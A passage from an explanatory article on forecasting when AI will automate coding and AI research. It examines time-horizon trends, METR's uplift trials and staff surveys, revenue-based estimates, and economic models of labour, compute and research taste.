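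The revised forecast included the code fix, improvements suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own. Together, these changes moved Lifland's median for time horizon extension from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The largest single change, 13 months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

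The authors regard revisions of this size as normal in a young field, and a 30% chance is still high enough to take seriously. But the original median was only 28 months away when they published it, and the corrections nearly doubled that time without any new evidence about AI.

### One number, two decades

The AI Futures Project dropped RE-Bench from its December 2025 model but kept the superexponential curve. The model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" plays the same role as r, but it applies to the effective compute each doubling needs rather than the time. A factor below 1 means that each doubling needs less effective compute than the one before. The median setting is 0.92.

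In February 2026, Thomas Kwa examined that model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He found that changing this factor, one of the model's 33 parameters, could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to determine the factor's value. His own model doesn't use time horizons.

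Lifland had tried to estimate the factor by comparing how hard different doublings felt, without checking what his answers implied for the forecast. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks gave 0.93, but comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. He kept a single value because it was simpler and because 0.7 fitted the past badly.

The forecast depends heavily on which of those answers is right. If effective compute keeps growing steadily, the time horizon would grow from METR's 27 hours to ten work-years in about 12 months with a factor of 0.7, 25 months with 0.92, and 34 months with 1, which is ordinary exponential growth. With a factor of 1.1, where each doubling is harder than the last, it would take 53 months. To find out soon which factor is right, METR would need many tasks that take people weeks or months, which are the hardest for it to time.

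## Uplift: measuring how much AI speeds up programmers

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project relied only on time horizons to estimate when AI will reach the automated coder milestone. It then added two other methods and gave the most weight to the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. If a company's programmers get as much coding done in one month with AI as they would in two months without it, the coding uplift is 2. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference.

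Forecasters have a rough idea of how large the uplift would be at a company with an automated coder, but they disagree enormously about what time horizon an automated coder would need. However, uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon.

### What uplift measures

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines uplift through a hypothetical choice. A company can either keep its AI or have all its staff do everything X times faster without AI. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would be indifferent. This is called labour uplift because it covers all research work, while coding uplift covers only programming. Hiring X times as many people would be worth much less than making the existing staff X times faster.

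The speed-up on a single task can be much larger than the uplift. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of Anthropic's staff say a task that suits AI takes them a quarter of the time or less. If such tasks used to fill 10 hours of a 40-hour week, a fourfold speed-up saves 7.5 hours, so the uplift for the whole week is only 1.23. The speed-up of a company's research overall is different again, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

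The share of code that AI writes is the least informative of these figures. A programmer might write 1,000 lines a week, 900 of them easy and 100 hard. If AI takes over the easy lines, it writes 90% of the code, but the programmer still has to give it instructions and check the results.

| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 easy lines | 15 | 4 |
| 100 hard lines | 15 | 15 |
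| Meetings, planning and other work | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 29 |

AI now writes 90% of the code. The coding uplift is 30 / 19, or about 1.6, and the programmer does the whole job about 1.4 times as fast. Even if instructing the AI and checking its work took no time, the coding uplift would be only 2, because the hard lines took half the coding time. To make the programmer ten times as productive, AI would have to take over work that used to fill 90% of the week, without supervision.

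Supervising AI agents takes a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

The amount of code is somewhat more useful than the share. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used a standard economic formula to estimate what this implies for researchers:

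researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The result hardly changes if code and other work substitute for each other more or less easily than the formula assumes. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

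These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, perhaps 1.8 times as many. Applying that figure to Anthropic would lower its estimated uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for diagramming a project's tasks and a whole statistical analysis redone for a single check. His central estimate was about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

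### METR's randomised trials

With a randomised trial, researchers don't have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

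AI has improved too much since then for this result to describe current tools. The result still matters because it shows that experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks, again with AI allowed or forbidden at random. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. A developer who takes 18% less time works 1 / 0.82 times as fast, so these results correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include a 9% slowdown.

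METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide most of the uplift. Suppose a developer has nine 2-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial finds no uplift.

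METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the refusals worse. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task. METR concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. The true speedup could be well above 1.2. However, the selection seems not to have affected most developers and tasks, which limits how far off the results could be.

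One solution is to compare two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to give up AI, and everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't leave out the tasks where AI helps most. But the pilot covered only one task, and AI tends to do best on tasks like this one, where the result is easy to measure. The comparison also doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI.

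### What Anthropic's staff report

The highest estimates of uplift come from asking people. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The 4x is the approximate geometric mean of widely varying answers from April 2026, when Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview than with no AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says staff were informally reporting about 12x by November. She thinks this fits the labour uplift of roughly 10x that she infers from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but she considers the 10x figure very uncertain.

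Redwood Research doubted that the real labour uplift could be 4. It guessed about 1.55 for all research work and 1.75 for research engineering, and complained that Anthropic hadn't published the question or said how seriously it took the answers. If the uplift really were 4, the post's forecast for an automated coder would have dropped from four years to about 1.3.

People may overestimate their uplift because they think about how long their current tasks would take by hand, including tasks they wouldn't have done without AI. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved two days of work, but the dashboard might not be worth two days. To separate speed from value, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of their work's value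 was only 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI, depending on the question's wording.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

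Anthropic's surveys also polled different groups, so part of any change between their results may come from who answered. For Opus 4.6 the company asked 16 people, whose answers ranged from 1.3 to 8 and averaged about 2.5. The April figure comes from a Slack poll of about 130 people. Another survey covered only power users, who gave a median of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a post quoted by the forum user wunan. METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

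### Whether a constant bias matters

The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argues that the trend is still informative unless the exaggeration has grown a lot. Whether this is right depends on what kind of bias stays constant.

The project tracks uplift minus one, which is the extra output that AI provides. In the surveys this rose from 0.25 to 3, or twelvefold. If staff always report twice the real benefit, the true figure rose from 0.125 to 1.5, which is also twelvefold. The surveys would then overstate the current level but still give the correct doubling time.

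If staff instead overstate the benefit by a fixed amount, the doubling time is wrong too. If that amount is 0.2, the real benefit rose 56-fold, from 0.05 to 2.8, so it doubled faster than reported. If it is 0.4, roughly the size of the error in METR's first trial, AI was slowing staff down at the start, so no doubling time can be calculated.

The bias could also have grown. If staff reported the benefit accurately at first but later overstated it threefold, the real increase was only fourfold, and the doubling time was three and a half months instead of two. This seems the most likely kind of error, because as AI gets better, people use it for more things they wouldn't otherwise have done, and fewer remember how long the work took by hand.

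METR's larger survey supports a slower trend. It used the same wording for each year, and the median respondent put the value of their work at 1.3 times the no-AI level in March 2025 and 2 times the no-AI level in March 2026. This implies that the value added by AI doubled about every seven months, although respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory. The rise from 4 to about 12 at Anthropic implies doubling in a little under four months.

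### The three-parameter forecast

The simplest version of the AI Futures Project's uplift forecast needs only the present uplift, the time it takes for uplift minus one to double, and the uplift at which AI becomes an automated coder. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for the present uplift, five months for the doubling time, and 20 for the automated coder threshold.

Kokotajlo treated METR's 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on the present uplift. He also considered the Anthropic survey's 4 and a private estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the uplift for all AI research work at 1.7. The surveys alone implied a doubling time of about two months. But Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its release date, so the group treated the last survey as if it had taken place when a model that good would have appeared on the longer trend. This lengthened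 the doubling time to three and a half months, which Kokotajlo raised to five because other researchers he respects thought progress was slower.

The forecast is then:

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

With Kokotajlo's numbers, log₂(19 / 1) is 4.25 doublings, which take 21 months. Uplift rises from 2 to 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028, and reaches 20 in May 2028.

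The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Kokotajlo's values.

| Input changed | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.5 | 5.2 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Present uplift 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
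| Doubling time 7 months | 4.25 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift needed 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift needed 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

Being wrong by a given factor changes the forecast most when the error is in the doubling time. If the present benefit is twice the estimate, the milestone comes one doubling time, or five months, sooner. If the doubling time is half the estimate, the wait is halved, so the milestone comes more than ten months sooner.

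But forecasters know the present uplift less precisely than the doubling time. Raising it from 1.04 to 4 increases the benefit 75-fold and makes the date 31 months earlier. The lower figure isn't a serious estimate for a leading AI company in August 2026, since it comes from open-source developers using 2025 tools, and METR thinks it is too low even for them. Raising the present uplift from 1.5 to 4 still moves the date by 13 months, almost as much as changing the doubling time from 3.5 months to seven, while the uplift needed affects the date least.

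There is a reasonable case that the present uplift is above 2. Kwa estimates the uplift for a researcher's whole job, and under his assumptions the coding uplift is the square of that number. Even after he corrects for wordier code, the coding uplift would be between 3.4 and 4.3. If Anthropic's coding uplift really was 12 in November 2026, the same formula puts the arrival of the automated coder only four months later. But Redwood Research's guess of 1.75 for research engineering would delay Kokotajlo's date by about two months.

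All of these dates depend on the benefit continuing to double at a steady rate, which requires AI to keep taking over harder work. In the programmer example, the coding uplift couldn't rise above 2 until AI learned to write the hard lines. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the forecast, thought that progress might slow if coding came to depend more on AI's honesty and judgement than on its technical skill. In the project's full model, uplift instead grows faster than the simple formula predicts, because the model assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task and the few tasks left for people disappear quickly near the end. The full model also accounts for changes in the growth of computing power and for AI speeding up its own development.

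### Forecasting from revenue

The group's other new method uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what a company's annualised revenue would be when it first has an automated coder. They expect growth to slow soon, so their median estimates for the current rate are five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

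Companies can measure revenue much more accurately than uplift, and customers who pay for AI presumably find it useful. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. It can rise because a company takes business from a rival, even if AI isn't improving any faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026. He doubts this could last, partly because there isn't enough computing power to serve so many customers.

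The biggest problem is deciding what revenue corresponds to the milestone. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a threshold ten times too high makes the forecast about 15 months too late. There is little evidence to correct such a mistake, because the revenue of a company with an automated coder depends not only on what the AI can do, but also on how many customers want one and what competitors charge. A company might also keep its best coding model for its own research and earn nothing from it directly.

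### Whether the three methods support each other

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave very similar dates for the automated coder. The group found this surprising and somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give, and the agreement made him slightly more confident in the forecast.

The methods use different data. Time horizons come from METR's tests of models, uplift from employees' reports, and revenue from customers. If one of these sources were badly misleading, a forecaster who used it honestly might get a date far from those the other methods give.

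But the dates also depend on Kokotajlo's judgment. He chose the threshold for each method, lengthened the doubling time for uplift and adjusted the growth rate for revenue. He had also been publishing forecasts of the same milestone for months. Someone who already expects an automated coder in 2028 may find inputs that lead to 2028 more plausible, even without calculating the result. The authors admit they may have been biased in this way. Eli Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift inputs.

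The three methods also share most of their other assumptions. In the full model, each method only helps set how capable an automated coder has to be. The same projection of computing power and software progress then determines when AI reaches that level, so if the projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early.

The group members' overall forecasts also differ much more than the forecasts Kokotajlo gets from different methods. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. They had the same data and model, so most of the gap of more than two years between Kokotajlo and Lifland comes from their judgement. Agreement among the methods would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each one without seeing the others' results.

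## How automated coding would speed up AI research

Even if coding were automated, researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. The speedup would depend mainly on how much of total research time these two steps take.

### One idea, from proposal to model

AI researchers have plenty of ideas but can't tell in advance which will work, as Steve Newman explains in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*. They find out by experiment, typically by training a new model with some change to the method and checking whether it turns out better.

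Suppose a researcher suspects that models would learn more if their training data came in a different order. The times below are invented, but the steps are typical.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the idea and plan a test | 2 | 2 |
| Write the code | 6 | 0 |
| Train small models with and without the change | 4 | 4 |
| Find and fix bugs | 3 | 0 |
| Repeat the test on larger models | 8 | 8 |
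| Write scripts to analyse the results | 1 | 0 |
| Interpret the results and decide what to do next | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

The automated coder cuts the project from 25 days to 15, so it goes about 1.7 times as fast. Computers are training models for 12 of those 15 days. The researcher can work on other ideas during that time, but each idea also needs computers, and at some point the company has none to spare.

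If the idea works, the company still has to train a model that uses it. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Companies can add some improvements to a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much this can achieve. The AI Futures Project's model originally left out this delay, and the group added it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

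### Amdahl's law

The example follows Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction f of the work becomes nearly instant and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating 50% of the work makes it twice as fast, 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and 99% makes it 100 times as fast. The last few percent increase the speed most, since going from 98% to 99% doubles it.

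These percentages are shares of working time, not of tasks. The speed-ups hold only if AI does its share in almost no time. If AI did 90% of the work but only ten times faster than people, the speed-up would be 5.3-fold instead of 10-fold.

For a whole company, the law also assumes that people can switch to whatever work is left. Suppose 50 employees write code and 50 plan experiments. Automating the coding doubles the company's output only if the 50 coders can plan experiments as well as their colleagues. If they can't, the company has as many useful planners as before and gains very little.

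As long as the tasks that only people can do are holding up the rest of the work, a company gains little from AI that does its existing tasks more cheaply, and needs AI that can do new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this difference. In its model, gains in efficiency give a company more AI labour, while gains in capability shrink the share of tasks that only people can do.

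### Adding experiment compute

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up in labour, but research also uses a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model, and 10% went to final training runs.

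A common way to combine the two inputs is the Cobb–Douglas form, which economists use for factories and whole economies:

research output = labour^α × compute^ζ

The exponents α and ζ determine how much each input affects research output. If α is 0.3, ten times as much labour with the same compute gives about twice the research output (10^0.3 ≈ 2). The results below combine this with Amdahl's law.

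| Share of labour automated | Labour speed-up | Research output, if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.0 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 7.9 |

AI that did 99% of researchers' work would therefore make research only four times as productive, unless the company also got more chips.

Coding agents also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The loss to research may still be small. By definition, an automated coder may use at most 5% of experiment compute, and giving up that much lowers research output by less than 4% if ζ is 0.7.

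Under Cobb–Douglas, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Many researchers doubt this, because somebody eventually has to run the experiment. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), allows for their view:

research output = [w × compute^ρ + (1 − w) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight on compute, and ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function. When ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, like cooks and ovens, so if compute stays at its present level, extra labour can raise output only up to a ceiling of w^(1/ρ) times today's output.

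The next table shows research output for three values of ρ, with equal weights on labour and compute.

| Increase in labour | ρ = 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The choice of ρ hardly affects the result of a tenfold increase in labour, but it almost entirely determines the result of a millionfold increase. The dispute over ρ therefore matters more for what happens after AI takes over research than for the first effects of automated coding.

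### Why ideas get harder to find

Progress can speed up less than research output does, because each improvement usually makes the next one harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labour to keep improving at the same rate. Extra researchers may also duplicate one another's work, and some problems have to be solved in order.

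The economist Charles Jones's model of innovation captures the first of these effects. If S is software efficiency and R is research output, then:

growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. With β at 0.65, once software has become five times as efficient, improving it by another 1% takes almost three times as much research output as it did at first.

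This limits what a single speed-up can achieve. Suppose research output is growing steadily and AI suddenly doubles it. Software progress also doubles at first, then slows as the easier ideas run out, and eventually returns to its old rate. The company's software ends up 2.9 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year, that is a lead of about eight months. Progress stays faster only if AI keeps taking over more of the work or getting better at it.

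The timelines model behind *AI 2027* left this out. It assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. The forecasters hadn't noticed this assumption, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. When they corrected it in December 2025 and also lowered their estimates of how much help earlier AI systems would provide, the median time to a superhuman coder grew by about two years. Including experiment compute, which the old model had also left out, added about another year.

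### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa of METR combined these pieces into a small model in February 2026. It consists of three equations:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

f = logistic(v × [ln(C × S) − ln E])

The first equation is a Cobb–Douglas function that applies Amdahl's law by dividing human labour L by 1 − f, which gives the labour speed-up. The second is Jones's model, written in terms of the change in S over time instead of its growth rate. In the third, effective compute, C × S, determines how much of the work AI can do. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it.

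| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's input |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| L | Human labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| f | Share of research tasks AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| R | Research output | Calculated |
| α, ζ | Returns to labour and to compute | Sum of 0.8 to 1, of which α is 12% to 35% |
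| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| v | How quickly automation rises with effective compute | 1/v of 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |

The least familiar of these is v, which describes how quickly AI takes on more tasks as effective compute grows. Across Kwa's range for v, effective compute has to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold for AI to go from doing half the tasks to doing 73% of them.

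Kwa ran the model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges. In the median run, AI becomes able to do 99% of AI research and development in 2032. By 2035, in most runs, software is at least a thousand times as efficient as in 2026, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same date. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, effective compute must grow about two-millionfold for AI to get from 37.5% of tasks to 99%. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, two-millionfold growth takes 5.7 years, until September 2031. The slower growth in chips and staff that Kwa expects after 2029 makes the date later, while faster research from automation makes it earlier.

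Kwa's forecast depends little on AI speeding up its own development. With α at about 0.21, the middle of the range, raising automation from 37.5% to 99% increases research output only 2.4-fold. Most of the growth in research output by 2035 comes from more computing power. A reader who thinks automated coding would do little for research could still accept most of the forecast.

Kwa deliberately chose three assumptions that make the forecast dates later: capability doesn't grow superexponentially, AI never does 100% of the work, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. Using a Cobb–Douglas function makes the dates earlier, because it sets no limit on how much research a fixed amount of compute can support. Kwa thinks this makes little difference, since the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. In runs that reach 99% automation around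 2034, compute per human or AI worker stays about the same.

The date is most sensitive to β and v. The division between labour and compute matters less because both grow quickly. Even with β at 0.9, which is near the pessimistic end, the median date is 2034.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, calls its inputs educated guesses, and puts little weight on the exact date. He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. But his idea of a wall includes growth in chips and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find nothing new to spend their resources on. That could well happen, and his own inputs already assume slower growth after 2029.

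### How the AI Futures Model differs

The AI Futures Project's model uses the same basic loop as Kwa's. Research improves software, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research. The main difference is that the AI Futures model treats coding and research taste as separate skills, whereas Kwa's treats all research work as one kind of labour.

In the AI Futures Model, coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each one. Multiplying the two gives research effort, which improves software according to Jones's model.

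The group divides the resulting scenario into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the automated coder milestone. In the second, AI's research taste improves until AI reaches the superhuman AI researcher milestone. In the third, AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

| | Kwa's model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
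| Parameters | 8 | 33 |
| Skills | One kind of research work | Coding and research taste |
| Can AI do all the coding? | No, it only gets closer | Yes |
| Labour and compute | Cobb–Douglas | Slight complements (median ρ of −0.15) |
| Time horizon | Not used | One way of setting the requirement for an automated coder |
| Forecast covers | The path to research automation | The path to superintelligence |

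In Kwa's model, more automation always helps, because some human work always remains to be reduced. In the AI Futures Model, coding eventually becomes so abundant that more of it hardly helps, and the company's progress depends on its chips and research taste. The coding milestone alone gives the company a limited boost, and the group's fastest scenarios also require research taste to improve quickly.

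Treating coding and research taste as separate skills requires more guesswork, and Kwa counts about six extra parameters for taste alone. These parameters are useful only if taste is a separate skill. Kwa thinks its early forms are an extension of the planning that coders already do. If so, an AI that could do all of a company's coding would already have some research taste.

### Did AI 2027 bet against Amdahl's law?

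*AI 2027* forecast that a superhuman coder would make software progress five times as fast as without AI, and that progress would be about 2,500 times as fast by the time of superintelligence. Newman thinks forecasts like these assume that no important part of the work will stay slow. By Amdahl's law, a 2,500-fold speed-up is possible only if at most 0.04% of the work continues at its old pace.

Newman thinks even the fivefold speed-up is a lot to expect. Engineers do much besides writing code, so AI would need a wider range of skills to automate 80% of their work. Automating 80% would make labour five times as productive, but research would speed up by less than that because it also depends on chips and data. If α is 0.3, fivefold research output takes about 214 times as much labour, so AI would have to do 99.5% of the work. A superhuman coder that left planning to people would do much less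 than that.

Amdahl's law is a weaker objection to the later numbers because it sets a limit only while people do part of the work. A superhuman AI researcher would do all of it at many times human speed, and the remaining limits would be computing power and the time experiments and training runs take.

Newman also describes how a company might get around those limits. AI could choose experiments that are 10 times as informative, learn 5 times as much from each, prevent bugs that would otherwise waste half the experiments, and run each experiment on a twenty-fifth of the compute. Together, these gains would multiply to a factor of 2,500 (10 × 5 × 2 × 25). Newman calls any one of them a remarkable achievement.

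Preventing bugs is the only one of the four improvements that clearly belongs to coding, and it contributes a factor of 2. Better code would also make experiments somewhat cheaper to run. But the improvements in choosing and learning, which together contribute a factor of 50, are matters of research taste.

### What company data show about labour and compute

Researchers at Epoch AI made the objection more precise by using an estimate from manufacturing. One study of American factories implies a ρ of −0.4 between labour and capital. Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if AI research had a similar ρ, unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times as fast.

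Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the figure for AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. Their method relies on how companies respond when wages rise relative to the cost of compute. A company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee, while one that can't will buy only slightly more.

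They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, so each 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. On this estimate, a company with enough AI researchers could keep speeding up its research with the chips it has.

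Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, which keep growing. They replaced research compute with the number of such experiments a company could run. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

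The two results differ because compute got much cheaper relative to wages while large experiments got more expensive. The data can't show whether researchers need compute in general or large experiments in particular. The data are also thin, because Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. In the second version, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

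The baseline estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, though the difference from 1 could be chance. An estimate of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, near the AI Futures Project's median of −0.15. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Can abundant labour save compute?

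Davidson's main reply to the compute objection is that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and plenty of labour can reduce how much each experiment uses. AI researchers could test ideas on smaller models, design each test more carefully and stop unpromising runs early. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed. If a new method trains equally good models with half the compute, the company can run twice as many experiments with models of that quality.

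This last argument fails if only experiments near the size of the largest models count. When algorithms improve, companies use the savings to train better models, so the experiments have to become more ambitious too. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If experiments of that size were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it didn't.

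That is good evidence against the most extreme version of the objection, that labour can't replace large experiments at all. It is weaker evidence that progress could speed up with a fixed number of chips, because total computing power grew throughout that decade and companies could run more small and medium-sized experiments every year.

According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a central question in the dispute is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. There is evidence both ways. Researchers already use tests on very small models to predict how larger ones will perform. But Chan, Winter and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high levels of training compute and relatively small ones at low levels. A company that tested it only on small models might have undervalued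 it.

Lifland suggests that companies could also change what they study. With almost unlimited labour, they could favour research that needs a lot of thought and few experiments. Current estimates of ρ would then be too pessimistic, because they describe research organised around scarce labour.

Cunningham and colleagues point to a limit on such a shift. AI may be most useful for improvements that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and some of these will run out. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no amount of work can make it more than twice as fast. Progress would then speed up for a while and slow down again, unless AI also got better at work that is harder to check.

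Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so compute wouldn't hold research back much until AI labour had grown many thousandfold. He doubts lower values partly because they would cap the pace of software progress at levels he finds implausibly low. He thinks unlimited superintelligent labour could surely make software progress more than 10 times as fast, and probably more than 30.

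But these ceilings also depend on the weights given to labour and compute. Davidson weights them equally and treats this choice as less important. If labour's weight is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to 6. So someone could agree with Davidson about how well labour replaces compute and still expect compute to limit progress fairly early.

AI companies could learn much more about how labour and compute affect research progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. Varying the number of people would be expensive, but a company could vary the number of AI agents instead. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

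## Research taste, and whether progress would feed on itself

Suppose Ana and Ben, who work at the same AI company, each want to train the best small language model they can from the same web pages. Each has an automated coder and 40 hours on one AI chip. Ana tries one training setting after another and keeps the best. Ben trains the same model three times to see how much the results vary by chance, notices that spam in the data is the main problem, and spends his remaining time testing ways to filter it out. After 20 hours, Ben's model is as good as Ana's will be after 40.

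Ana and Ben have identical coders and chips, but Ben has more research taste. One way to measure taste is to compare how much compute people need to get the same result. By that measure, Ben has twice as much taste as Ana.

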